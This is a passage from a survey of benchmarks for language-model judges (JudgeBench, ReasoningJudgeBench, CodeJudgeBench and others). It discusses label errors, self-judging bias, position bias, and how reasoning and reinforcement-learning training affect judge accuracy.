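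Tan and colleagues infer that programs are harder to evaluate than mathematical solutions, whose logical errors tend to be easier to identify. The form of the answers may also matter. A judge that has solved a mathematics problem can compare its number with the answers in the two responses. Comparing programs with its own correct program doesn't work in the same way, because two correct programs may look quite different and a wrong one may differ from a correct one by a single condition. The judge has to trace what each program does or find an input on which one fails.

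### Pairs that a judge wrote itself

GPT-4o wrote all 700 responses in JudgeBench, and the filter kept only questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable. That could put it at a disadvantage as a judge. To measure any disadvantage, JudgeBench repeated the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator, which gave 270 pairs: 154 in knowledge, 51 in reasoning, 34 in mathematics and 31 in coding.

| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
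|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |

Claude scored almost 20 points lower on its own pairs than on GPT-4o's. Its scores on GPT-4o's pairs were similar in all four subjects, so the larger share of knowledge questions in the new set doesn't explain the drop. The new pairs seem somewhat harder in general, since GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on them, even though it no longer had to judge its own responses. But most of Claude's drop probably comes from judging its own responses.

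The likely reason is that a model repeats its mistakes. If Claude got a question wrong on four of five attempts, it will probably get it wrong again as a judge, and its answer may then match the wrong response in the pair.

The two sets of pairs rank the two models in opposite orders, so neither set is a fair test of which model is the better judge. A fair test would need pairs written by a third model. GPT-4o's score of 56.6%, which drew the most attention to the benchmark, is also lower than it would be on equally hard pairs written by another model. However, the lower score is the relevant one for some purposes, such as best-of-N selection in which a model judges its own responses.

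The method also becomes harder to apply as generators improve, because a model that answers almost everything correctly leaves few questions to build pairs from. Claude gave both correct and incorrect responses to 233 of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 347 for GPT-4o. The method excludes the hardest questions too, those the generator always gets wrong, because they provide no correct response for a pair.

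### Wrong answer keys and pairs with no winner

An outcome label is only as good as the answer key and the program behind it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for faulty labels by running 114 models on seven benchmarks, including most of JudgeBench. They assumed that the chance of model $m$ agreeing with the label on item $i$ is

$$P = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

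Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model agrees with the label starts at $c_i$ for very weak models and approaches $d_i$ for very strong ones. On a sound item, $d_i$ should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$, and flagged it if the $d_i = 0$ version fitted better, meaning that models became *less* likely to agree with the label as they got stronger.

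They flagged 14% of the knowledge pairs they analysed, 7% of the mathematics pairs, 5% of the reasoning pairs and 3% of the coding pairs. A flagged item is worth checking but does not necessarily contain a mistake, because a very tempting wrong answer can produce the same pattern. Across all seven benchmarks, a strong model reviewed the arguments on both sides and classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or open to dispute.

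The cases that they checked by hand show several ways in which a label can fail:

- A calculus question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path. The answer is 209.1 metres, but the MMLU-Pro key has 198.7. JudgeBench copied the key, so a response that gives 198.7 beats one that gives 202.7, though both are wrong.
- MMLU-Pro expanded many questions from four options to ten, with a language model writing the extra options. On how viruses most commonly kill cells, this added an answer that textbooks also support, and JudgeBench treats it as wrong.
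- Two responses to an algebra problem both reach the correct sum, 14. One leaves out the letter of the option and the other writes it eight times instead of five, and the label prefers the first. The format check should have removed this pair.
- A program failed because it used a library that the testing system didn't have. The program that passed is slower and would probably exceed the time limit on the website that set the problem.

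Li and colleagues checked JudgeBench's labels by having a member of their team review every pair that, according to the labels, GPT-6 Astra or a much cheaper judge called JEV had got wrong. The reviewer could see neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts. One of the paper's authors settled the cases in which a language model disagreed with the reviewer. Of GPT-6 Astra's 24 supposed errors, the review confirmed five, found GPT-6 Astra right on two, and found no clear winner in the other 17. A score of 93% may thus be close to the highest meaningful score on this benchmark.

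The labels are much more reliable for evaluating weaker judges. On 60 pairs, GPT-6 Astra matched the label and JEV didn't, and the reviewers agreed with the label on 56 of them. The reviewers belonged to the research team and checked few pairs that both judges had got right, so this isn't an estimate of the error rate for the whole benchmark. But it suggests that JudgeBench can distinguish a weak judge from a strong one, even if it can no longer distinguish between two strong ones.

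### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A label can also be right about the final answer and still favour the worse argument. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines a small model's solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and sorts them into four kinds. In the first, the error has no effect on the answer, as when a solution finds $x = -5$ instead of 5 but the question asks for $|x|$. In the second, the solution skips a necessary check, such as whether it is dividing by zero, and the answer happens to be right anyway. In the third, the answer is right because of a numerical coincidence. In the fourth, called a "miracle step", the correct expression suddenly appears after a broken derivation.

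JudgeBench's filter probably makes lucky answers more common. A model that picks one of ten options at random has a 41% chance of being right at least once in five attempts ($1 - 0.9^5$), which is enough to keep the question. A model that is right 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of giving a mixture of right and wrong answers. Questions on which the model is guessing are therefore more likely to pass the filter than questions it can reliably answer. The prompt also told GPT-4o to take its best guess if it couldn't determine the answer.

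Land and Bikel describe a pair that appears to result from this process. The question asks which of four qualities is *not* on a list of things to consider when choosing an opinion leader for a publicity campaign. Both responses describe all four qualities as important and then give a guess. One guess matches the answer key. A judge can get this pair right by knowing the textbook the list comes from, or by luck, but not by comparing the arguments.

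It is unclear how often a right answer in JudgeBench rests on a bad argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) analysed 24 solutions that had a correct final answer and an error somewhere in the reasoning. The argument for the answer failed in only two of them. The other errors were in side remarks, in attempts the model abandoned or repaired, or in calculations where the error was too small to change the conclusion. This is reassuring, but the sample is small, and the raters had disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning.

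*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, general-purpose models reached correct answers through faulty reasoning much more often than models specialised in mathematics. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct gave the right answer with no intermediate calculation. In another, a model assumed three values of a function without justification and derived the answer from them. JudgeBench's responses also came from a general-purpose model of 2024 working on hard questions, so they may well contain more of these cases than the sample of 24 suggests.

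Whether a label based on the final answer is good enough depends on what the judge is for. If a developer wants to pick the answer most likely to be correct from several attempts, the label measures the right thing, because a correct answer reached by luck is still correct. In training, a judge that rewards lucky solutions reinforces the habits that produced them. If someone wants to know whether an argument is sound, the label can be wrong. A judge that prefers a valid solution with a slip in its last line to an invalid one that reaches the correct answer is marked wrong.

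### Small splits and a narrow range of subjects

Tan and colleagues tested whether the knowledge split was large enough by expanding it from 154 pairs to 770. Six judges kept the same ranking, though their scores moved by up to 4.3 points. The matching ranks slightly overstate how reliable the original split is. On that split, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led GPT-4o by 51.3% to 50.7%, a difference of one pair, so the order could easily have been reversed. On the larger set, the gap was six points. The original split can separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 27 points lower, but not two judges of similar ability. The other three splits are even smaller, and the researchers did not repeat the test on them.

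The need for an automatic check limits the subjects JudgeBench can cover. Every question has a short final answer or a set of tests, which rules out proofs, essays, advice and anything else without a single result to compare. Even in mathematics, JudgeBench leaves out LiveBench's olympiad problems. The "reasoning" split consists of puzzles from one source, so a good score there is weak evidence that a judge can follow a legal argument or a causal explanation. Later benchmarks such as ReasoningJudgeBench keep the outcome labels but draw on more kinds of reasoning.

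## Outcome-labelled benchmarks covering more kinds of reasoning

In May 2025, Xu and colleagues argued that JudgeBench's 350 pairs covered too few kinds of reasoning, and that other judge benchmarks mostly tested whether style swayed judges and took their reasoning questions from fairly easy mathematics and programming. That left little evidence on whether a judge could assess other kinds of reasoning, such as an argument about causes or a rule inferred from examples. Their benchmark, ReasoningJudgeBench, applies JudgeBench's method to 1,483 pairs from a wider range of sources.

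### What ReasoningJudgeBench contains

| Split | Pairs | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 598 | ReClor, reading questions from professional exams (289); Boolean expressions (161); Folio, problems in formal logic (88); ARC-Challenge, school science (60) |
| Mathematics | 260 | OlympiadBench (184); AIME 2024 and 2025 (38); multi-step arithmetic (38) |
| Specialist subjects | 300 | SuperGPQA, a collection that spans 285 graduate disciplines |
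| Everyday | 325 | Adjective order (114); causes (89); pronouns (68); StrategyQA, questions with unstated intermediate steps (54) |

A multi-hop question takes several linked inferences to answer. The tasks on Boolean expressions, arithmetic, adjectives, causes and pronouns come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a 2025 collection of harder versions of an older set of puzzles.

GPT-4o answered each question 20 times. When it gave both right and wrong answers, Xu and colleagues kept the right answer and the wrong answer that were closest in length. Ten right and ten wrong answers, for example, give 100 possible pairs, so the lengths within a pair can match more closely than on JudgeBench, where the lengths are equal only on average.

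Because it draws 20 responses per question rather than five, ReasoningJudgeBench includes more questions that GPT-4o got wrong only once or twice. If GPT-4o gets a question right 95% of the time, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers rises from 23% with five attempts to 64% with twenty. This is probably how ARC-Challenge, an old and fairly easy collection, still supplied 60 pairs. The AIME problems were hard enough for GPT-4o that it produced only 15 usable pairs, so the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to write more.

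### A pair with nothing to calculate

One everyday pair of responses answers a question about a short passage in which two friends are travelling in Europe. One friend suggests going to London to visit his uncle, and the passage then says that "he" has not seen members of his family for a while. The question is who "he" is. The response labelled correct says the passage is ambiguous, because either the friend or the uncle could have gone a long time without seeing relatives. The other response argues that "he" must be the friend, because "his" and "he" most naturally refer to the same person.

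JudgeBench has nothing like this. Compare one of the AIME pairs, which asks for the sum of all number bases $b > 9$ in which 17 divides 97. In base $b$ these numbers are $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$, so for some whole number $k$

$$9b + 7 = k(b + 7), \qquad b = \frac{7(k-1)}{9-k}$$

Both responses get this far and then try values of $k$. One stops at $k = 7$, which gives $b = 21$, and answers 21. The other goes on to $k = 8$, finds $b = 49$ as well, and answers 70. A judge can tell which answer is correct by trying $k = 8$.

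No such check exists for the pronoun. The label depends on someone's reading of two English sentences, and a sensible person could prefer the response labelled as worse. Some of the causal items may have the same weakness, since they build on research that compares models' causal judgments with people's. Debatable answer keys could therefore partly explain a low score on the everyday split.

### Scores by kind of reasoning

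All scores in this table are swapped-order accuracies, so guessing earns about 25%.

| Judge | Multi-hop | Mathematics | Specialist | Everyday | Overall | Same response chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 77.6% | 90.4% | 65.3% | 58.2% | 73.1% | 87.5% |
| o4-mini | 74.9% | 89.6% | 59.3% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.4% | 76.5% | 46.7% | 42.2% | 59.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.1% | 86.2% | 41.7% | 40.0% | 58.5% | 72.9% |
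| RM-R1 32B (trained judge) | 52.5% | 69.2% | 28.0% | 33.8% | 46.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 51.3% | 54.2% | 39.3% | 32.3% | 45.2% | 73.5% |
| J4R 7B (trained judge) | 43.8% | 61.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 45.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.8% | 33.8% | 17.7% | 20.0% | 24.3% | 48.9% |

The overall score counts every pair equally, so the multi-hop split makes up 40% of it. For GPT-4o, the four percentages correspond to 307, 141, 118 and 105 correct pairs, which gives

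$$\frac{307 + 141 + 118 + 105}{1483} = \frac{671}{1483} = 45.25\%$$

This sum is worth doing because the paper's results are inconsistent. Its main results table swaps the multi-hop scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so GPT-4o is listed with GPT-4o-mini's 40.1%, which would lower its average to 40.7%. Xu and colleagues repeated the swap in the July 2026 conference version. The figures above come from the fuller appendix table in the 2025 version, where the splits and averages agree.

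o1 scored 90% in mathematics but 58% in everyday reasoning, a gap too large to be explained by chance, since the margins of error are about 4 and 5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that judges are relatively strong in mathematics and struggle with reasoning in natural language. That fits the reasoning models, which can solve a contest problem and compare their result with the two answers they are judging. It fits ordinary models less well. GPT-4o did about equally well on mathematics and multi-hop questions, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (not in the table) did better on multi-hop questions (48.7%) than on mathematics (38.1%).

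A judge's strength in one subject may carry over only weakly to another. RM-R1 32B, a judge trained with reinforcement learning, got 69% of the mathematics pairs right but only 28% of the specialist ones, close to the score expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct performed almost exactly like the coin-flipping judge described at the start. It was right in both orders on 24% of pairs and made the same choice in both orders on 49%.

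### Contradictory verdicts on harder pairs

Before building the benchmark, Xu and colleagues measured how often 11 judges picked the same response after the order of the responses changed. They used JudgeBench and three collections that need less reasoning: one on helpfulness and safety, one on long answers to open questions, and one on summaries. The judges were far less consistent on JudgeBench than on the others. The researchers concluded that judges guess more as tasks become harder, and that training with reinforcement learning had not fixed this.

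Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. A judge can be right in both orders on a pair only if it makes the same choice in both, so swapped-order accuracy can't exceed consistency. If the researchers measured difficulty by swapped-order accuracy, as they do elsewhere in the paper, the two would tend to fall together anyway. Position bias can also make a judge inconsistent without random guessing.

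Their own later results also complicate the claim. They report accuracy and consistency on JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench for two small judges, the existing open judge CompassJudger and J4R, which they trained from it. ReasoningJudgeBench was harder for both. Subtracting accuracy from consistency gives the share of pairs on which a judge was wrong both times.

| Judge and benchmark | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changed its choice |
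|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger 7B, JudgeBench | 49.1% | 19.7% | 31.1% |
| CompassJudger 7B, ReasoningJudgeBench | 37.7% | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| J4R 7B, JudgeBench | 56.9% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| J4R 7B, ReasoningJudgeBench | 45.0% | 35.5% | 19.5% |

Neither judge changed its choice noticeably more often on the harder benchmark. Both lost accuracy because they consistently picked the wrong response, so a consistent judge may still be inaccurate. Judges thus seem to become less consistent when they move from chat to reasoning, but not necessarily when they move from easier to harder reasoning tasks.

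Judges can contradict themselves in other ways too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges score two answers separately and then compare them directly. The answer with the higher score often did not win the comparison. GPT-5-Chat did better than most but still performed poorly on the harder half of the material.

### Training a judge to ignore the order

Xu and colleagues built J4R, short for Judge for Reasoning, to fix the inconsistency. They started from a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a model writes a group of answers to one prompt and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. In their version, the group contains 32 verdicts on the same pair, 16 for each order of the responses. A verdict earns 1 point if it is right, plus or minus half a point for following the required format. Its *advantage*, which decides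 how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

$$A = \frac{R - \bar{R}_{32}}{s_{32}} + \frac{R - \bar{R}_{16}}{s_{16}}$$

where $R$ is the verdict's reward, $\bar{R}$ is an average reward and $s$ is a standard deviation, first over all 32 verdicts and then over the 16 in the same order. The first term ties the two orders together. The second makes sure that a good verdict still gets full credit in an order in which the judge usually fails. With about 10,000 training pairs, this raised CompassJudger's swapped-order accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench from 37.7% to 45.0%. Ordinary GRPO reached 41.3% on the same data, or 42.0% when the judge saw each pair in both orders as separate examples and trained for twice as long.

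The gain looks much smaller under the other scoring rule. Average single-order accuracy, calculated from the formula that links the two rules, rose only from about 53.4% to 54.8%, much as it had on JudgeBench. GPT-4o has almost the same swapped-order score as J4R, but its average single-order accuracy is about 58%. J4R makes up the difference by changing its verdict less often when the order is swapped. A developer who can show a judge each pair only once would probably do better with GPT-4o, ignoring cost.

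J4R's training questions came from MATH and ReClor, and ReClor also supplies nearly half of the multi-hop split, although with different questions. The largest gains were in the splits closest to this material. In a second experiment, the researchers started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which had not been trained as a judge. Its score rose by 26 points in mathematics and 12 in multi-hop reasoning, but by 8 in specialist subjects and less than 2 in everyday reasoning. So the training taught more than ignoring the order of the answers, but some of what it taught doesn't seem to transfer well to material unlike the training questions. The training also made J4R worse at judging chat, lowering its score on the collection about helpfulness and safety from 83.3% to 77.8%.

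### How broad the benchmark is

The splits are less varied than their names suggest. Nearly half of the multi-hop pairs come from one set of exam questions, and another 161 concern Boolean expressions. More than a third of the pairs in the everyday split test the order of adjectives, which few people would think of as everyday reasoning. Xu and colleagues list inductive, causal and commonsense reasoning under this split, and the adjective task is presumably the inductive part.

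This makes o1's weak result hard to interpret. It got 189 of the 325 everyday pairs right. If it could only guess on the 114 adjective pairs, it would have got about 28 of them right, and so about 161 of the other 211, or 76%, almost the same as its multi-hop score. If it got all the adjective pairs right, it got only 75 of the others, or 36%. Without scores for each source, we can't tell whether the drop from 90% to 58% reflects a general weakness in everyday reasoning or trouble with one odd task.

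The specialist split has the reverse problem. Its 300 pairs are a random sample from a collection covering 285 disciplines, so most disciplines can have only a pair or two. The split may be a fair test of specialist knowledge as a whole, but a hospital or a law firm can't learn much from it about how well an LLM judge performs in its own field.

GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the responses, which probably lowers its own score as a judge, as on JudgeBench. It beat the weaker GPT-4o-mini by 11 points on multi-hop questions but got 25 fewer everyday pairs right than GPT-4o-mini, which scored 40.0% on them. A judge that repeats its own misreadings would produce this kind of result, although the everyday gap is barely large enough to rule out chance.

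### The latest scores on ReasoningJudgeBench

The most recent published scores appear to be in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (October 2025), which presents FARE, a family of open judges trained on a mixture of tasks.

| Judge | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 70.3% | 58.3% |
| FARE-20B | 64.3% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 59.7% | 51.5% |
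| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 59.4% | 50.5% |

When Xu and colleagues tested o1, it scored 83.7% on JudgeBench and 73.1% on the newer ReasoningJudgeBench. GPT-5 scored about one point higher on JudgeBench, a difference of four pairs, and more than six points higher on ReasoningJudgeBench. The prompts may have differed, but ReasoningJudgeBench seems to have had room to show progress that JudgeBench could hardly show.

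FARE-20B scored almost seven points higher than gpt-oss-20b, the model it started from. Its training data included questions from ReClor, Folio and StrategyQA, the sources of 431 of the benchmark's 1,483 pairs. The developers searched for overlapping text to keep test questions out of the training data, but training on the same kinds of question probably still helped, so the gain may overstate how much better FARE would be on unfamiliar kinds.

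These figures are more than a year old. Li and colleagues report that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 94.7% on the JudgeBench pairs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra would very likely beat GPT-5 on ReasoningJudgeBench too. The margin is harder to guess, because nobody has audited the answer keys of the everyday split as others have audited JudgeBench's.

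### Programs, repairs and tests

ReasoningJudgeBench leaves out programming, which was still difficult for strong judges in 2025. On PPE, o1 was right in both orders on 94.9% of the mathematics pairs but only 52.6% of the pairs of short Python programs. JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs were too few to study this closely. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, built 5,352 pairs from a pool of 1,055 contest problems. The judge has to decide by reading, without running any code, and faces three tasks:

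- *Code generation* (2,103 pairs): the judge sees two programs for the same problem, one of which passes all the tests.
- *Code repair* (2,409 pairs): the judge also sees a faulty program and its error message, and chooses between two attempts to fix it.
- *Test generation* (840 pairs): the judge sees the problem and two proposed tests, each consisting of an input and the output that a correct program should give. One of the outputs is wrong.

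Seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the programs. Jiang and colleagues chose strong models because their mistakes tend to be subtle. Each score averages the judge's accuracy over both orders of presenting the two programs, so a judge guessing at random would score about 50%.

| Judge | Generation | Repair | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
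| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.1% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught 70B (trained judge) | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged almost all of JudgeBench's coding pairs correctly, and the new coding pairs are somewhat harder. The models in the top four rows reason at length before answering, and the smallest of them outscored a trained judge almost nine times its size.

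Most judges did worst at judging tests. In the other two tasks, a judge can look for a flaw in a program, but here it has no program and must work out the correct outputs for two different inputs itself. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* also ran this task with swapped-order scoring, and gpt-oss-120b scored 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Jiang and colleagues also divide the pairs into easy, medium and hard, and many judges score below 50% on the hard ones. These low scores follow largely from the definition of difficulty, which is based on how many of the leading judges got a pair right. They don't show that the judges are worse than chance at difficult programming problems. The results are also less precise than the large number of pairs suggests, because several pairs can come from one problem.

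Using several generators makes it possible to check whether judges have particular trouble with their own work. Twelve judges averaged 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs and 62.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and every judge did worse on Gemini's. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 11 points above average on both sets, so it showed no particular trouble with its own programs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 6 points below average on its own programs and 1 point below on Gemini's. This effect is far weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20-point drop on JudgeBench. Reasoning models may be less likely to repeat a mistake when they judge, or self-judging may matter less for code.

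Moving the correct response from one position to the other still changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Claude 3.7 and RM-R1 32B favoured the second response on all three tasks, while Qwen3-32B leaned towards the first for new programs and the second for repairs. A correction for a judge's position bias would therefore have to be specific to the task.

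Scoring programs one at a time avoids position bias but creates ties. On a scale from 1 to 5, QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, lower in 7% and the same in 47%. If ties were broken at random, QwQ-32B would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it compared the programs directly. Most of the loss comes from the coarse scale, but direct comparison also seems to help a little.

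Text that has no effect on how a program runs also influences judges. Their average accuracy was 69.3% on bare code, 70.3% with the programmer's comments left in and 71.4% with the whole response. Comments can explain what a program is supposed to do, so using them is reasonable, but they can also be false. In the conference version of *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added misleading comments and renamed variables, and found that all the models were sensitive to such changes. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that code judges match people fairly well on average but depend heavily on the prompt and the form of the task.

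### Tool choices, single answers and pictures

Other benchmarks have checkable labels for tasks that don't end in a number or a program. When2Call tests whether an assistant chooses the right action for a request: answering directly, calling a software tool, asking a follow-up question or declining. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* turns 300 of its prompts into 900 pairs by pairing the correct action with each of the other three. GPT-5 scored 75.8% with swapped-order scoring, and the small FARE-8B scored 80.3%. However, FARE had trained on pairs from When2Call's training set, so it may have learned that benchmark's conventions about when to ask and when to decline.

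*JudgeBoard* (2025) has models judge answers to questions in mathematics, science and common sense one at a time rather than in pairs, which is closer to the position of someone with only one answer to check. Small models did much worse than large ones, but having several small models discuss the answer substantially improved their reliability.

M-JudgeBench, from *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), extends the approach to questions about images. Some of its pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer, and these vary in whether the responses come from the same model and in whether the reasoning is short or long. In other pairs, one response reaches the correct answer but makes a mistake in its reasoning, such as misreading the picture, a logical fallacy or a copying error, so the judge can't find the better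 response by comparing final answers.

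## Experiments on judges that reason before deciding

If a benchmark tests reasoning, a judge should score higher on it when it reasons than when it answers straight away. Researchers can check this by running judges on the same benchmark with and without reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 models suit this test because each has one mode that answers quickly and another that reasons at length first. Both modes use the same parameters, so a difference in score can't come from one judge being larger or knowing more.

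### The same model with and without thinking

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the two modes on RewardBench. They also tried to improve the quick mode by adding worked examples, a rubric for each kind of task, or a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over both orders of the responses, and its computation as a multiple of the plain quick mode's.

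| Qwen3-4B as judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1 |
| With seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| With a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| With a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

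Thinking added 10.5 points with 1.8 times the computation, while the worked examples added 4.5 points with 8.2 times. The examples need so much computation because the judge has to read all seven before every pair. But they are a weak baseline for judging thinking. The reference answer did better, adding 6.2 points with 1.4 times the computation, although the 1.4 probably leaves out the computation Claude used to write the answer.

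Thinking helped more in RewardBench's reasoning section than in difficult chat for all three models that Jayarao and colleagues tested, although they say it made the most difference in difficult chat. The gains in reasoning and difficult chat were 19.0 and 18.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 21.1 and 13.5 for the 1.7-billion model, and 18.8 and 2.1 for the 0.6-billion model. So RewardBench's reasoning pairs do seem to test reasoning. The format clue in the mathematics pairs was present with and without thinking, and it is hard to see why thinking alone would make a judge so much better at using it.

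Part of the gain from thinking comes from greater consistency. On a sample of reasoning pairs, the 4-billion-parameter judge chose the same response in both orders 76.4% of the time in quick mode and 96.4% when thinking. By the formula that links the two scoring rules, its swapped-order accuracy on reasoning would have risen from about 65% to 94%, a gain of 29 points instead of 19.

Thinking helped less with safety. For the two larger models, a rubric worked better, probably because it described what a proper refusal looks like and when refusing is wrong, which a judge can't work out without being told. The smallest model stayed below 50% on both safety and difficult chat, even when thinking.

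Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, extended the comparison to JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their quick mode still wrote a short explanation, so they compared a little reasoning with a lot. Across the three benchmarks, the extra computation brought the largest gains in mathematics and coding. Safety and knowledge questions gained little, and on some of them the thinking judge did worse.

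| Judge | Quick | Thinking | Tokens used when thinking, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6 |

These are overall accuracies on the study's evaluation data. Thinking made the 4-billion-parameter judge more accurate than one twice its size. The computation required looks much higher than in the first study because Zhang and colleagues count the tokens the judge writes, whereas the first study's measure also includes reading the prompt.

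The models were poor at deciding when to reason. When prompted beforehand to decide whether a pair needed careful reasoning, they output "yes" more than 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to make that choice instead. On pairs similar to its training data, it matched the accuracy of reasoning about every pair with about half the compute, which suggests that many pairs don't need long reasoning.

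A mathematics problem from JudgeBench shows how thinking can change a judge's choice. The problem requires counting how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor of 7, so the answer is 8. The quick judge preferred a response that had miscounted the contribution of 49, because its explanations were more detailed. The thinking judge did the calculation and chose the other response.

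In the second example, about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the quick judge was right and the thinking judge wrong. Zhang and colleagues present such cases as reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. But the thinking judge also treated the wrong option as correct, while the quick judge gave credit for detail and for committing to a single option. The thinking judge's mistake looks more like the result of a missing fact, and the quick judge seems to have been somewhat lucky.

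Thinking helps a judge more when it can work out the answer than when it has to recall it, as with o3-mini on JudgeBench. The gains could come entirely from the judge solving the questions itself, so they don't show that it follows the arguments in the responses.

### Judges trained to reason

Some developers train judges to reason by reinforcement learning. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, started from small Qwen2.5 models and had them think before giving each of two responses a score from 1 to 10. The training reward has four parts:

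- 1 point for correct formatting, with deductions for errors.
- 2 points for ranking the responses as the reference scores do, or a loss of 1.5 for failing to.
- Up to 1 point for scores close to the reference scores.
- 0.2 points if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the reference.

If the reference scores are 8 and 5, a well-formatted judgment with scores of 9 and 5 receives 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8, and a well-formatted judgment with scores of 5 and 6 receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

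The 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels on the PandaLM test set 78.3% of the time. The model it was built from agreed 64.0% of the time before training and 73.6% after training to imitate reference judgments. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, reached 78.7%. On a second test, labeled by GPT-4, the judge's lead over the imitation-trained model was smaller, at 83.7% to 82.0%.

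Chen and colleagues also estimated what share of the questions in each of PandaLM's five domains need reasoning to judge. JudgeLRM's advantage over the imitation-trained judge grew by about 2 points for every 10-point rise in that share. The fit is close but rests on only five domains. Rewarding the judge for longer reasoning left agreement at 78.3% and lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 75.1 to 71.3.

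Both tests measure agreement with preferences, and JudgeLRM learned from GPT-4's scores, so the results are weak evidence that it can check whether an answer is correct. It did less well on harder material, scoring only 64.7% on RM-Bench when *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it alongside that paper's own judges.

RM-R1 first classifies each question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem itself and then compares the responses with its solution. For a chat question, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them and applies them. In training, the model first learns to imitate about 8,700 judgments by stronger models such as o3, each of which explains why the labelled response is better. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and -1 for a wrong one. A second version skips the imitation stage because it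 starts from Qwen models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Judge or reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 95.1% | 70.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 92.5% | 70.1% |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen2.5 Instruct | 91.4% | 79.1% |
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek's version of Qwen | 90.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 72.5% |
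| JudgeLRM | 75.2% | 64.7% |

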